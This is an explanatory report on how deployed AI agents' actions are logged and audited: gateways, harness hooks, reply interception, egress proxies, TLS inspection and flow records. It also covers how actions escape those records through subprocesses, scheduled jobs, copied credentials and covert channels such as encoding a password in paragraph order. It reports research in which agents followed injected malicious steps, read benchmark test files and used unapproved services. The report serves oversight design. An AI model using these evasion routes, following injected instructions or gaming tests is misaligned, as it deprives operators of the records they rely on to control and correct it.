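AWS also has a general audit service, CloudTrail. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail doesn't log operations on or inside a resource by default, and that AWS charges extra to log them. Tool calls through a gateway are probably such operations, so a customer who uses CloudTrail may still have no record of them.

Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for connecting agents to business systems, has unusually detailed documentation. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* lists nine types of audit event, including logins, permission decisions and completed tool calls. The entry for a tool call includes the user, agent, tool, session, duration and any error, but by design omits the arguments.

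Solace's audit log is on by default, but operators can turn it off for individual components. The system then still enforces permissions but records only that logging is off. Operators can also lose records by filtering out messages with low log levels. Granted permissions are logged at the lowest level, "debug", and denied ones at "warning". An operator who keeps only messages at "info" or above would lose every record of a granted permission, but would keep the later record that the tool ran.

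Each Solace entry has a random identifier for the process and a sequence number that starts again at 1 when the process restarts. A gap in the sequence numbers can reveal lost entries within one process. But if the counter also advances for messages that the operator discards, those will look like losses too. Because the process identifiers are random, they can't show that the log of an entire process is missing.

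| Record | Tool arguments | What can leave entries out |
|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Gateway log | Not among the listed fields | Traces normally cover only a sample of requests |
| Google's log for its own MCP servers | Available through a separate, optional Model Armor log | Data Access entries are off by default |
| AWS AgentCore Gateway log | In the request body | CloudTrail, the general audit service, omits data operations by default |
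| Solace Agent Mesh log | Deliberately excluded | Operators can turn it off or filter out low-level messages |

The logs also differ in which component writes them. Google and AWS run gateways outside the harness, so a compromised harness can't rewrite the gateways' log entries unless it also gains access to the cloud account. In Solace Agent Mesh, the agent's task loop writes the entry after the tool returns, so a fault in that loop could affect both the action and its record.

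A gateway log's durability also depends on where it is stored. Solace relies on the storage system the customer chooses to retain audit entries and protect them from changes. It doesn't hash, seal or expire the entries itself.

### Hooks inside the harness

A hook is a point at which a harness runs an extra program, for example just before a shell command or just after a file edit. Hooks can capture actions that don't pass through a gateway. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the search and security software company used hooks to monitor Cursor, an AI coding tool, on its employees' computers. A script of about 280 lines recorded each event in a local file, and Elastic's existing monitoring software uploaded it.

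In the two months after a rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. These events outnumber the tool calls, despite the article's title. A single shell command can trigger one event before it runs, another afterwards and a third for the completed tool call, and the script also records when sessions start and end. The number of actions is therefore probably well below 13 million.

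The data still contained things that a gateway log would miss. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Employees used more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Elastic's earlier list included only the servers that people remembered to mention. A gateway would have recorded only the servers that an administrator had placed behind it.

Elastic chose a fail-open design so that a logging fault wouldn't interrupt anyone's work. When Cursor waits for permission, the script approves the action before writing anything to disk, rather than committing a log entry first. Elastic could use Cursor's fail-closed hook setting for selected actions.

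Two problems during the rollout show that hooks can record nothing without anyone noticing. Cursor silently failed to run the script if its path contained a space. It also read its hook settings only at startup, so machines that appeared to have the script installed recorded nothing until their users restarted Cursor.

A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and users can edit their own log files before the upload. On machines that got their hooks through the company's Cursor account, developers can avoid them by logging in with a personal account. Elastic suggests comparing the events with an inventory of machines that have Cursor installed. That could reveal a machine that has sent nothing, but not one whose user has deleted a few entries.

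The hook log isn't an independent record either, because Cursor controls when the script runs and what information it receives. If a bug causes Cursor to skip an event, the script can't detect the omission. Elastic's log can show that a separate program stored what the harness reported, but not that the harness reported everything.

### Intercepting the model's reply

Tool calls can also be recorded after the model replies but before the harness handles the reply. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that modifies the software libraries a harness uses to contact a model. A developer installs it by adding two lines of code. When a reply contains a tool call, the system sends the tool's name and arguments to its own gateway and pauses the agent until it gets a decision.

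The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks or leaks, such as a database command hidden in a query. It then applies the operator's policies and can allow the call, block it or send it to a person for review. It signs each record and adds it to a hash chain. The system supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go.

In a test of 1,000 calls on a local installation, AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would hardly notice this, since model replies often take a second or more. AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set assembled by Yuan and colleagues. It flagged six of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries containing "OR".

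These results measure delay and attack recognition, not coverage. The paper is subtitled "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", but its threat model excludes calls made outside the modified libraries.

AEGIS receives the model's request before the harness acts on it, so unlike a log written when the tool runs, it could preserve requests that a harness like SWE-agent rejects without logging. For the same reason, an AEGIS entry for an approved call doesn't prove that the tool ran.

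Another weakness in the code sample for the hash chain is that the hash doesn't cover the decision to allow or block the call. The sample computes each hash from only the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash. If the full system works the same way, someone with access to the log could change "block" to "allow" and the chain would still pass its checks.

The three recording points compare as follows:

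| Recorder | What it can capture | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway on the network | Calls from any harness to tools behind the gateway | The gateway's administrator, or someone who can connect the agent directly to a tool |
| Hooks in the harness | Shell commands, file access and calls to both local and remote MCP servers | A user with administrator rights on the machine, or the harness's maker through an update |
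| AEGIS | Tool calls in model replies that arrive through a modified library | A developer who removes the two lines or uses another library |

An organisation could use a gateway together with hooks, since removing the hooks from a laptop doesn't give a developer control of the company's gateway. Both would then record calls to tools behind the gateway, but only the hooks would record shell commands.

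### Keeping arguments without keeping secrets

Auditors often need the arguments passed to a tool, but these can contain passwords, medical details or customers' addresses. Copying them into a log gives more people access to this data, and the copies may outlast the originals.

Solace avoids this problem by excluding the arguments. Its tool-call entries therefore have at most three of the four fields in the worked example of Record Fidelity, and their fidelity by that measure can't exceed 75%, even if every call has an entry. An entry could show that an agent used the customer database at 3 p.m., but not whether the agent looked up one customer or copied the entire list.

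For remote tools, MCP lets a server mark certain arguments for the client to copy into the headers. In the specification's example, the client copies a database tool's region argument into the headers and leaves the query in the body. A gateway could log the headers and ignore the body. Any system on the route that logs headers will also store the marked values, so the server's developer has to choose them carefully. Some values are encoded in Base64, but anyone can decode it.

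Elastic keeps more detail but limits who can read it. Its script records full command lines, which can include passwords, and general security staff can't read these fields. Elastic says it doesn't collect file contents, prompts or model replies. But each entry also includes the original data from Cursor, and Elastic says this captured new fields from the day they appeared. If a future version of Cursor added file contents to that data, they would enter the log before anyone had decided to collect them, unless the script filtered them out.

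Redaction removes sensitive values and keeps the rest. AEGIS includes code that replaces items it recognises, such as email addresses and card numbers, with labels. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to email a customer's social security and card numbers to `alice@example.com`. Applying the code to that call would hide both numbers and the recipient's address, so an investigator would know that the agent tried to email sensitive data, but not to whom.

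Pattern matching can also remove harmless data and miss secrets. The card-number pattern in AEGIS matches any run of 13 to 16 digits, so it could erase the time of an event, since a modern timestamp in milliseconds has 13 digits. An ordinary password has no standard format, so it may well stay in the log.

Another option is to keep the full arguments in a separate store with tighter access and a shorter retention period. The main log would hold a hash of the arguments, as the approvals in Zhao's email case hold a hash of each attachment. If an investigator gets a copy of an email from the mail server, comparing hashes shows whether it matches the call in the log. The hash should include a secret key, because otherwise someone could work out a phone number by hashing every possible one. Once the full arguments have expired, though, investigators can't use the hash to establish what the agent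 sent unless they find a copy elsewhere.

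## What can a network proxy or flow record show about an agent?

A tool gateway can't log an upload that a script makes from inside a shell command, but the upload still has to cross the network. If the agent's environment has only one way out, the operator can record the upload there. How much that record shows depends mainly on whether the operator can read encrypted traffic.

### One way out

A firewall or the operating system blocks every outgoing connection except those to an egress proxy. To reach a website, a program gives the proxy the site's hostname, and the proxy checks it against a list of allowed hosts before connecting. The proxy also looks up the site's IP address, because an agent that could send lookups to any server could smuggle data out in the hostnames it looked up.

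Anthropic documents a set-up of this kind for shell commands in Claude Code, its coding agent. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network namespace, a private networking environment with no direct connection to the outside. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the only exit is a local socket leading to a proxy outside the sandbox. Programs find the proxy through standard settings such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Most database drivers ignore these settings, so they can't connect at all, even to an allowed host. A recorder needs this behaviour, because traffic that avoids the proxy fails instead of leaving unrecorded.

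But the sandbox is off by default, and it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own web-fetching tool, local MCP servers and hooks all run outside it. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The model can also rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, and in the most permissive mode it needs no approval to do so. Administrators can turn off both the fallback and the reruns. To route the other tools' traffic through the same network exit, they have to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

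An operator can log this traffic with their own software by replacing Anthropic's proxy. Claude Code has two proxy ports, and a command can use either. If the operator replaced the proxy on only one port, their log would omit traffic sent through the other.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts with network access off. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning it on for local commands gives them unrestricted direct access unless the operator also enables a separate proxy feature. An operator who turns on only network access therefore has no proxy record. By default, Codex also answers web searches from an index OpenAI maintains, so even a complete proxy log wouldn't show a connection to the site whose text the agent read.

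Hostnames in a proxy log can be misleading. In an attack called DNS rebinding, someone who controls a domain gives a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and a different one when the proxy connects. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort and recommends further controls at a lower layer if hostile name servers are a concern. A useful log would include both the hostname and the address the proxy connected to.

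Domain fronting is harder to spot. A program connects to an allowed host on a shared content network, then names a different site inside the encrypted request. Anthropic warns that its proxy could let this through, since it relies on the hostname the program supplies and doesn't decrypt traffic by default. The log would then contain the wrong destination.

### Reading encrypted traffic

Most internet traffic uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts data between a program and a server. A proxy can read it only by becoming an endpoint of the encryption. Suppose a script wants to upload a file to `files.example.com`:

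1. Beforehand, the operator creates a private certificate authority, which issues the certificates that servers use to prove their identity. The operator installs the authority's own certificate in the agent's environment, so programs there trust anything it signs.
2. The script asks the proxy to connect it to `files.example.com`.
3. The proxy opens an encrypted session with the real server and checks the server's certificate.
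4. The proxy creates its own certificate for `files.example.com`, signs it with the private authority and presents it to the script.
5. The script accepts the certificate and opens a second encrypted session, which ends at the proxy.
6. The proxy decrypts the upload, logs what it needs, encrypts the data again and sends it to the server. The reply goes through the same process in reverse.

*Build Implementation*, part of a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), demonstrates the same pair of sessions for traffic arriving at an organisation's own servers. Here the inspecting device can use the servers' real certificates and private keys, so it doesn't have to create substitutes.

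A proxy can log a connection without decrypting the traffic it relays. Routers and other network devices can produce flow records, which summarise packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol.

| | Intercepting proxy | Proxy that only relays | Flow record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Hostname, address, port and full web address | Hostname the program asked for, address and port | Address and port |
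| Time and byte counts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but estimated if the device samples packets |
| Requests and replies | Yes | No | No |
| Program or tool call responsible | Not normally | Not normally | No |
| Typical weakness | Sessions exempt from decryption | False hostnames | Small transfers, if the device samples packets |

A proxy can tell agents apart if each has its own login, but it needs information from the operating system to identify the process that opened a connection.

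Intercepting proxies often leave some traffic encrypted. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for SSL/TLS Inspection Proxy*, a set of security requirements for these products, defines a "bypass" operation that lets a session through without inspection. An operator might use it for banking or medical sites. The proxy should log bypassed sessions too, or someone reading the log could think they never happened.

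### What can interception still miss?

Certificate pinning prevents interception by making a program accept only a particular certificate or key. The proxy's substitute certificate doesn't match, so the connection fails. An operator who needs the program to work will probably exempt its server from decryption, so the proxy can record only the hostname and byte counts. A 2015 internet standard let websites send pins to browsers, but the main browsers have dropped it, and pinning is now mostly up to individual app developers.

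The first message of a TLS session normally includes the server's name in readable form, so even a passive monitor can log it. With Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the monitor can log only a public name that many sites may share. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies the method, which became a proposed internet standard in March 2026.

ECH is less of a problem for a proxy that programs have to ask for a connection, because they still give it a hostname. It also doesn't let a program bypass an intercepting proxy. Under the IETF standard, a proxy that doesn't support ECH ignores the encrypted name and answers as the public one. If the program trusts the proxy's certificate for the public name, it can retry without ECH. Otherwise, the connection fails. Organisations can also turn ECH off on machines they manage. Counting uses of ECH doesn't show how many names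 a monitor is missing because, under the standard, programs should send a realistic dummy when they have no ECH settings for a server.

QUIC, a transport protocol standardised in 2021, encrypts much of the information that network monitors used to read, including acknowledgements. HTTP/3, the version of HTTP that runs over QUIC, followed in 2022. QUIC uses UDP, a simpler protocol than the TCP that most proxies handle. Operators commonly block QUIC so that programs fall back to TCP. Claude Code's sandbox blocks all outgoing UDP, whereas Codex's optional proxy accepts UDP by default.

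These measures help little if a program encrypts a file before uploading it. An intercepting proxy would log the full request, but the file inside would be unreadable. An agent with a shell can encrypt a file in one command, and no network standard can prevent it. The operating system's record might show which file the command read.

### What interception costs

An intercepting proxy checks server certificates on behalf of every program behind it, so a mistake in the proxy affects them all. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) looked for intercepted connections by comparing the browser named in each request with the way that browser normally starts a TLS session. It found interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, and interception made security worse for 97% of those intercepted. The corresponding figures were 6.2% and 32%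 for a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% and 54% for Cloudflare, a large content network. These figures include interception by antivirus software on people's own computers as well as by network devices.

*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) reports tests of 13 network products, four of which didn't validate certificates at all. An attacker between one of those four and the internet could have impersonated any website. Both studies are old and the products have probably improved, but the risk comes from the design. An operator should test whether a proxy rejects expired, forged and mismatched certificates before trusting it with an agent's traffic.

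TLS 1.3, the current version, has also made it harder to read traffic without intercepting it. Organisations used to decrypt copies of traffic passively, using a server's long-term key. As Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) explain in NIST's final guide, TLS 1.3 protects past sessions even if someone later compromises the server, which interferes with passive decryption. The guide demonstrates two passive alternatives. In one, the organisation gives the server temporary keys and shares them with the monitoring system. In the other, software on the server copies the key of every session.

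Both alternatives require control of the server, and NIST's *Now Available* describes the guide's scope as application servers within an organisation's own data centres. An agent's operator usually controls only the client end of the connection. *AgentSight* works at that end, reading data inside the machine's encryption library before encryption or after decryption, so it needs no substitute certificate. It slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%, though with only three runs per task. It reads data only from libraries it has hooked, so it could miss traffic from a program that brings its own encryption code.

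Decryption also gathers sensitive material in one place. In *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, an earlier draft of the NIST guide, Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024) warn that recorded traffic remains at risk until the organisation destroys either the recording or the keys. They want stored traffic to stay encrypted and to be kept only for a limited time. The final builds encrypt stored keys under a master key held in dedicated hardware, and move keys only over a separate, restricted network. For an agent, the plaintext would include passwords and access tokens, and the whole conversation with the model if the harness's traffic goes through the same proxy.

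Interception can keep some of these secrets away from the agent. Claude Code has an experimental setting that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real password. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the password when it forwards a request to an approved host. The agent can't leak a password it doesn't have, but someone who took over the proxy could get every password it holds. If the proxy logged each request before replacing the placeholder, the real password would stay out of the log.

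Souppaya and colleagues also discuss users' expectations of privacy, and say that organisations should accept inspected connections only from people who know about the inspection. If an agent shares a laptop with its user, a proxy for the whole machine would decrypt the user's browsing too. Running the agent in its own container and intercepting only that container's traffic would avoid most of this problem.

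Souppaya and colleagues, several of whom worked for companies that sell inspection products, value network records because a compromised machine may not report everything it does. Much of this benefit doesn't require decryption, because a relaying proxy or a flow record can show that a connection took place without storing anyone's passwords.

### Flow records and sampling

A flow record typically gives two addresses, two ports, the protocol, start and end times, and counts of packets and bytes. One long connection can produce several records, because devices close a record after a set time and start another. The byte count usually includes packet headers and data the sender had to resend, so it is somewhat larger than any file being transferred.

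Flow records can also test whether all of the agent's traffic leaves through the proxy. If a router outside the agent's environment exports the records, they should show the proxy's address as the source of every outgoing flow. A flow that comes directly from the agent's machine means some traffic is bypassing the proxy.

Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets, such as one in every 1,000, and multiply the results by 1,000. If the router samples at random with probability *p*, the chance that a transfer of *n* packets leaves no trace is:

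**chance of missing it = (1 − p)ⁿ**

At about 1,400 bytes per packet, a 40 MB upload takes roughly 28,600 packets. The router would sample about 29 of them, and the chance of missing the upload is less than one in a trillion, though the estimated size would typically be off by about 7.5 MB. But OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a malicious script sends an outside server just the agent's latest code commit. If that takes 10 packets, the router has a 99% chance of missing it. At this sampling rate, a transfer has to be at least about 4 MB to have a 95% chance of being noticed.

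Sampled records can't show that every connection has an entry, although they are good evidence about large transfers. IPFIX sequence numbers don't reveal the missing connections, because packets that sampling skips leave no gap in the numbering.

### How does a monitor estimate what it missed?

Some monitors receive a copy of every packet instead of a sample. Traffic keeps flowing even when a monitor is overloaded, so the monitor can miss packets. A proxy avoids this because it carries the traffic itself, but it can still fail to write a log entry.

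Zeek, an open-source network monitor, estimates its losses from TCP acknowledgements. The receiver of a TCP connection regularly reports how much data has arrived. If it acknowledges everything up to byte 3,000 but Zeek has copies only up to byte 2,000, then Zeek must have missed a packet. Its estimate is:

**estimated loss = acknowledgements of data the monitor never received ÷ all acknowledgements**

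If 30 of 20,000 acknowledgements refer to missing data, the estimated loss is 0.15%. The acknowledgements come from the computers at either end of the connection, so the estimate doesn't depend on the monitor detecting its own failure.

A low estimate can still be misleading. If Zeek misses an entire connection, it misses the acknowledgements too, and the estimate doesn't change. An average over several minutes can also hide a short burst of heavy losses. The estimate can also be too high. If a network sends requests and replies along different routes and Zeek monitors only one of them, it may report enormous losses even when it captures every packet on that route. The method doesn't work for QUIC, which encrypts its acknowledgements.

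### A 40 MB upload with no tool call

Suppose a company's router counts every packet and exports a flow record for a machine that runs an agent. The record shows that the machine sent 40 MB to port 443 at an outside address and received 0.7 MB between 14:03:10 and 14:03:42. The agent's tool log contains no reference to this address or to any upload. The log entry closest in time is a shell command at 14:02:55, `python build_report.py`.

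If the router is outside the agent's control and no other machine shares the address, the record shows that this machine sent about 40 MB to that destination. The 0.7 MB that came back is about what the acknowledgements alone would take up. Port 443 suggests an encrypted web connection.

The record doesn't establish that a tool call is missing from the log, because the Python script may have made the upload, in which case the log has an entry for the call that caused it. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmless example. An agent checking a bibliography ran one piece of code, which its log recorded as a single action. The operating system's record showed that the code connected to a citation database 35 times to look up seven titles.

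The upload might also have nothing to do with the agent's tools. Backup software could have made it, or the harness could have sent a crash report. Requests to the model could also add up to 40 MB, because harnesses usually resend the conversation with each one, and 100 requests of 400 KB would be enough. That many requests would be unlikely within 32 seconds, but they could easily account for a similar figure in a daily total.

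The record also doesn't show what the machine sent or who received it. The 40 MB could be customer data or a public video, and the address could belong to a content network that hosts thousands of sites. Comparing the amount with earlier runs may not help much. Bühler and colleagues counted 145, 125 and 165 connections to the same database in three runs of the bibliography task, all of which passed the task's tests. One run also contacted three sites that the others didn't.

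In Zhao's terms, the claim that every tool call is in the log is undecidable on this evidence. The claim that the tool log has an entry for every upload of more than 10 MB from this machine is contradicted, whoever made the upload.

An investigator could next look for the same connection in the proxy's log, which might give a hostname. The operating system's record could then identify the process that opened the connection. Bühler and colleagues combine records similarly, matching addresses from Linux Audit to hostnames from Zeek. If the process turned out to be `build_report.py`, the tool log would have recorded the call but not the upload. If the process were instead a second shell command that the harness had started for the agent, and the tool log had no entry for that command, the log would be missing a tool call.

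## Which actions leave no entry at the gateway?

A tool gateway would not have recorded the 40 MB upload, whether a logged script or an unrelated program made it. An out-of-band channel is any path by which an agent can have an effect without passing through the recorder. Most agents have several, usually ordinary features of the product.

| Channel | Example | What a tool gateway logs | Where else a record might exist |
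|---|---|---|---|
| Tools built into the harness | The agent edits a file | Nothing | Harness, operating system |
| Tools on the model provider's servers | The model searches the web | Nothing | The provider's response |
| Unregistered tool servers | A developer connects a server that the company doesn't know about | Nothing | Harness, egress proxy, the server itself |
| Subprocesses | A script uploads a file | At most the command that started the script | Operating system, egress proxy |
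| Shared storage and memory | One agent leaves a note that another acts on | At most the reading and writing of the note | The storage system |
| Scheduled jobs and standing rules | A rule forwards every incoming email | At most the call that created the rule | The mail server |
| Credentials usable elsewhere | A program on another machine uses a copied access key | Nothing | The service that accepted the key |
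| People acting for the agent | A colleague makes a payment at the agent's request | At most the request | The payment system, under the colleague's name |

### Tools that don't go through the gateway

A harness runs its built-in tools itself, so calls to them normally don't cross a gateway. Checks inside the harness can miss them too. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, as it stood in March 2026, the tool checks in OpenAI's library for building agents cover only functions that developers write. They don't cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and patching files, or tools that OpenAI hosts. A log written from these checks would include a custom database lookup but not a shell command.

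An operator can sometimes move a built-in tool behind a gateway. Anthropic documents a setting in Claude Desktop that sends page fetches through the operator's own MCP server, and a gateway in front of that server could log each fetch. If the server isn't connected, the fetch fails instead of going out directly. But some older versions of the app ignore the setting, so Anthropic recommends disabling the built-in fetch tool as well. The app's list of allowed hosts doesn't apply to these fetches, so the operator's server has to enforce its own limits.

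Tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search, are harder to bring behind a gateway. The only detailed record is in the provider's response, and the customer usually has nothing to check it against. The response can also include a request for a tool that hasn't run yet. If the model calls one of Anthropic's tools and one of the customer's at the same time, Anthropic's tool may not run until the customer returns the result from its own tool.

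Claude Desktop's list of allowed hosts doesn't apply to web searches that the provider runs. The app reports each search to the company's monitoring system, but includes the search terms only if the company turns on an extra setting.

A provider can call even a customer's own tools from its side. OpenAI's *MCP connections* explains that when an agent on OpenAI's Agents API uses an MCP server over HTTP, the connection starts from OpenAI's service by default. A proxy around the agent's environment can't log that connection. The customer can instead start the connection from the agent's environment, or run the server there as a local program. To log calls that start from OpenAI's service, the customer could give OpenAI the address of a gateway that forwards them to the server, provided that OpenAI's service can reach the gateway.

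OpenAI's Responses API, another way to build agents, includes the arguments of every MCP call and the server's output in each response. OpenAI keeps this data for 30 days if the customer has storage turned on and hasn't arranged for zero retention. It suggests that customers also log the data themselves. Without its own log, a company that discovers a problem after six weeks may have no record of the calls.

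Elastic found more than 300 MCP servers on its employees' machines, which shows how incomplete a register of tools can be. An unregistered server is even harder for a company to find if OpenAI's service connects to it, because the company's own machines never contact the server. The company could search its saved API responses, which list the tools imported from each server. A registered server can also pass requests on to other services, and the gateway then logs only the call to the registered server.

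### Why one command can hide many actions

As in the `pip install` example, a script opens files, connects to hosts and starts other programs through the operating system, not the harness. The agent's trajectory (the harness's log of reasoning, actions and results) therefore contains one command and none of the files or hosts the script accessed, unless the script printed them.

Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy (published October 2026) to record what happens inside such commands. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. Recording begins after the machine is ready and stops before AgentSpy collects the results, so setup and collection don't look like the agent's work.

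In a constructed example, a script uploads the user's private keys and then runs the check the agent expected. The trajectory contains one successful tool call, while the system-call record shows a program opening a key file and connecting to an unapproved host.

An outside record can also show that something didn't happen. In a real run, the agent tried to search Google Scholar with a script that failed because a component was missing. The trajectory contains the command and the error message. AgentSpy's record also shows that the script contacted no host and opened none of the task's files.

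The main experiment used 77 tasks from a benchmark covering fields such as software engineering and mathematics. Three models, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, attempted each task three times using OpenAI's Codex harness. All three attempts passed the benchmark's tests in 88 combinations of task and model.

Two of the researchers then inspected AgentSpy's reports on those 88. They found 16 with activity that was unrelated to the task and not visible in the test results. These included eight in which the agent used an irrelevant online service and six in which it read the benchmark's own test files.

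Some of this activity probably appears in the trajectories too, and Bühler and colleagues don't measure what share of actions the trajectories omit. Their headline figure of 92.2% is how often a set of runs of the same task had more similar commands, files and hosts than a set that included runs of a different task, so it is not a coverage rate.

The claim that AgentSpy's evidence is complete at the operating-system boundary needs some qualification. AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls such as reads and writes to a file that is already open, so its log shows that a program opened a file but not how much it read. It also relies on Linux Audit, which can lose records under heavy load.

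### Effects that come later or through someone else

In its security test, AgentSpy missed attacks with delayed effects. The agent received instructions containing a hidden malicious step in 25 runs and carried out that step in 18. AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18. In the other four, the agent changed a project's settings in a way that could later send the project's code to an attacker. No rule applied because the change stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work and nothing left the machine during the run.

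A scheduled job can take effect weeks after an agent creates it. When Claude Desktop runs one of its own scheduled tasks, the harness starts again and can log tool calls as usual. But if an agent uses a shell command to add a job to the operating system's scheduler, that job runs without the harness. Services can also act on standing instructions. Suppose an agent creates a mail rule through the gateway and the mail server then forwards 1,000 messages. The gateway's log includes every tool call but none of the forwarded messages.

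Shared storage lets agents communicate without using a messaging tool. If two agents have direct access to the same disk, the gateway logs nothing when one writes a file and the other reads it. Even if the gateway logs both actions, the entries may not show that the file was a message. Bühler and colleagues cite a case disclosed by OpenAI in which agents building a spreadsheet together were supposed to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading each other's files, so they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. Similarly, a note saved to an agent's long-term memory in March could cause an action in April.

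Access keys often work from any machine, so if an agent copies a key to another computer, requests from there can reach the service without passing the gateway. An agent can also use somebody else's key. Anthropic warns that many organisations share hosts such as a cloud provider's API address, so a command could send data to an outside account through an approved host. A proxy log that contained only hostnames would show nothing unusual.

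Agents can also ask people to do things. If an agent emails someone to request a payment and that person makes it, the gateway may log the email, but only the payment system records the payment. A gateway record that covers every payment the agent made may therefore still be incomplete if it is claimed to cover every payment the agent caused. No recorder around the agent can capture what people do at its request, although the operator can require people to note when they act on an agent's request.

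### Recorded actions with hidden meaning

An agent could also hide a message in an action that the gateway logs correctly. For instance, it might send an approved weekly report in which the order of the paragraphs encodes a password. The log has an entry for the email, but a reader may not realise what the email conveyed. *HANSARD* groups such encodings with unrecorded side effects because neither leaves a gap in the sequence numbers, but they need different remedies. Adding a recorder can help with an unrecorded side effect, but it won't reveal what the order of the paragraphs means.

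In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from leaking the confidential data it works on. Even a program that can't write files or send messages can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can measure the slowdown. Lampson called this a covert channel, a path that nobody intended to carry information. Closing it completely would require the program to put the same load on the machine regardless of the data, which could be very inefficient. A more efficient option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

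An agent can encode up to log₂ *n* bits of data in a choice among *n* equally acceptable options. Choosing one of eight paragraph orders can therefore carry three bits, and a 256-bit encryption key would take 86 such choices. An operator can reduce this leakage by fixing the paragraph order, sending messages at set times or having other software rewrite them, but can't eliminate it while the agent still makes choices whose results outsiders can observe.

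Even a low limit may not protect a small secret. Under the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria, covert channels slower than one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. At one bit per second, the key would leak in just over four minutes.

A detailed log at least gives investigators a chance to decode a hidden message later. They would need the full text and exact time of each message, which a log of hashed arguments doesn't preserve.

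### Keeping credentials at the gateway

One remedy is to make actions fail unless they go through the gateway. If only the gateway has the password to a payment system, the system will reject an agent that contacts it directly.

OpenAI offers a version of this for sandboxes it hosts. A network proxy swaps placeholders for real secrets, as in Claude Code's experimental setting. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, customers who host their own sandbox can get the same behaviour by running such a proxy themselves. If only the proxy has the secret, every successful use of it must pass through the proxy, so logging each one there would produce a complete record of those uses.

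A placeholder can't replace every credential, because some services require the client to sign requests using the actual secret. For these, OpenAI recommends keeping the secret in the customer's application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. The application can then log each use. Secrets supplied to a local MCP server are less protected, because other code in the same environment can read them.

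An agent could also bypass the gateway with an old or newly created key. Deleting a secret from OpenAI's store doesn't cancel it at the service that issued it, so an earlier copy may still work. An agent with enough permissions could create a new key through the gateway and then use it outside the gateway, which would log the key's creation but not its later use. Operators should therefore restrict key creation and regularly compare the service's list of active keys with those the gateway holds.

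Keeping credentials at the gateway is probably the best of these remedies for payments, databases and other services that require a login. It does not help when an agent uses local files, public websites or an outsider's account.

### Receipts from the receiving service

The service that receives a request could keep the record instead. The signed receipts in *Notarized Agents* use a protocol called Sello, which works as follows:

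1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute a different key.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner and signs it.
4. The service publishes the receipt in a public append-only log.
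5. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, then verifies and decrypts the receipts.

A participating service would issue a receipt for any request that included the token, whether it came from a gateway, a shell script or a scheduled job. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log.

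Receipts could be good evidence of actions that an agent's log omits, but *Notarized Agents* calls missing receipts "at best an indirect signal of misbehavior". An owner who finds none can't tell whether the agent was idle or acted somewhere that issues no receipts. If the agent used a different token, the receipt would be in the log under that token's hash, where the owner wouldn't look. The paper, a draft from May 2026, also puts adoption at zero and says that services have no inherent incentive to take part.

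### Listing the channels and testing the list

*HANSARD* requires a published list of recorded and unrecorded channels as part of a "readiness profile", which also limits what investigators can conclude. If the operator had no protected recording, investigators can use the remaining evidence only to suggest hypotheses. To name a responsible party, they would need independent records from different organisations.

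A list like this takes little effort to write and makes a claim much clearer. An operator could state, for example, that the gateway records all payments, that the provider's responses are the only record of web searches, and that nothing records what people do at an agent's request. But the list can include only channels that the operator knows about.

It also has to match each machine's actual settings. If a company manages Claude Desktop's configuration centrally but leaves the list of allowed hosts unset, sandboxed shell commands in coding sessions can't reach any host. On a machine with only a local configuration file, an unset list normally doesn't limit them. On Windows, shell commands in these sessions run outside the sandbox and can reach any host the company's network allows. A single entry for "shell commands" could therefore be wrong for some machines.

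*HANSARD* describes its recording points as ones an agent must pass through to act at all. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet through an internal service for installing software packages. Operators therefore have to test whether an agent can bypass the recording points. One way is to attempt a harmless action over each route that the list marks as closed or recorded, check that it either fails or leaves an entry, and repeat the test after every update. Services that the agent can reach for other purposes need the same test, even if nobody thought of them as a way out.

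## How are records from several agents and providers joined?

When an agent hands part of its work to another company's agent, no single log covers the whole job. The first company logs the handover, the second logs what its own agent did, and a third may run the tools. An investigator has to work out which entries belong together. Times and account names may not be enough if an agent makes several similar calls a second.

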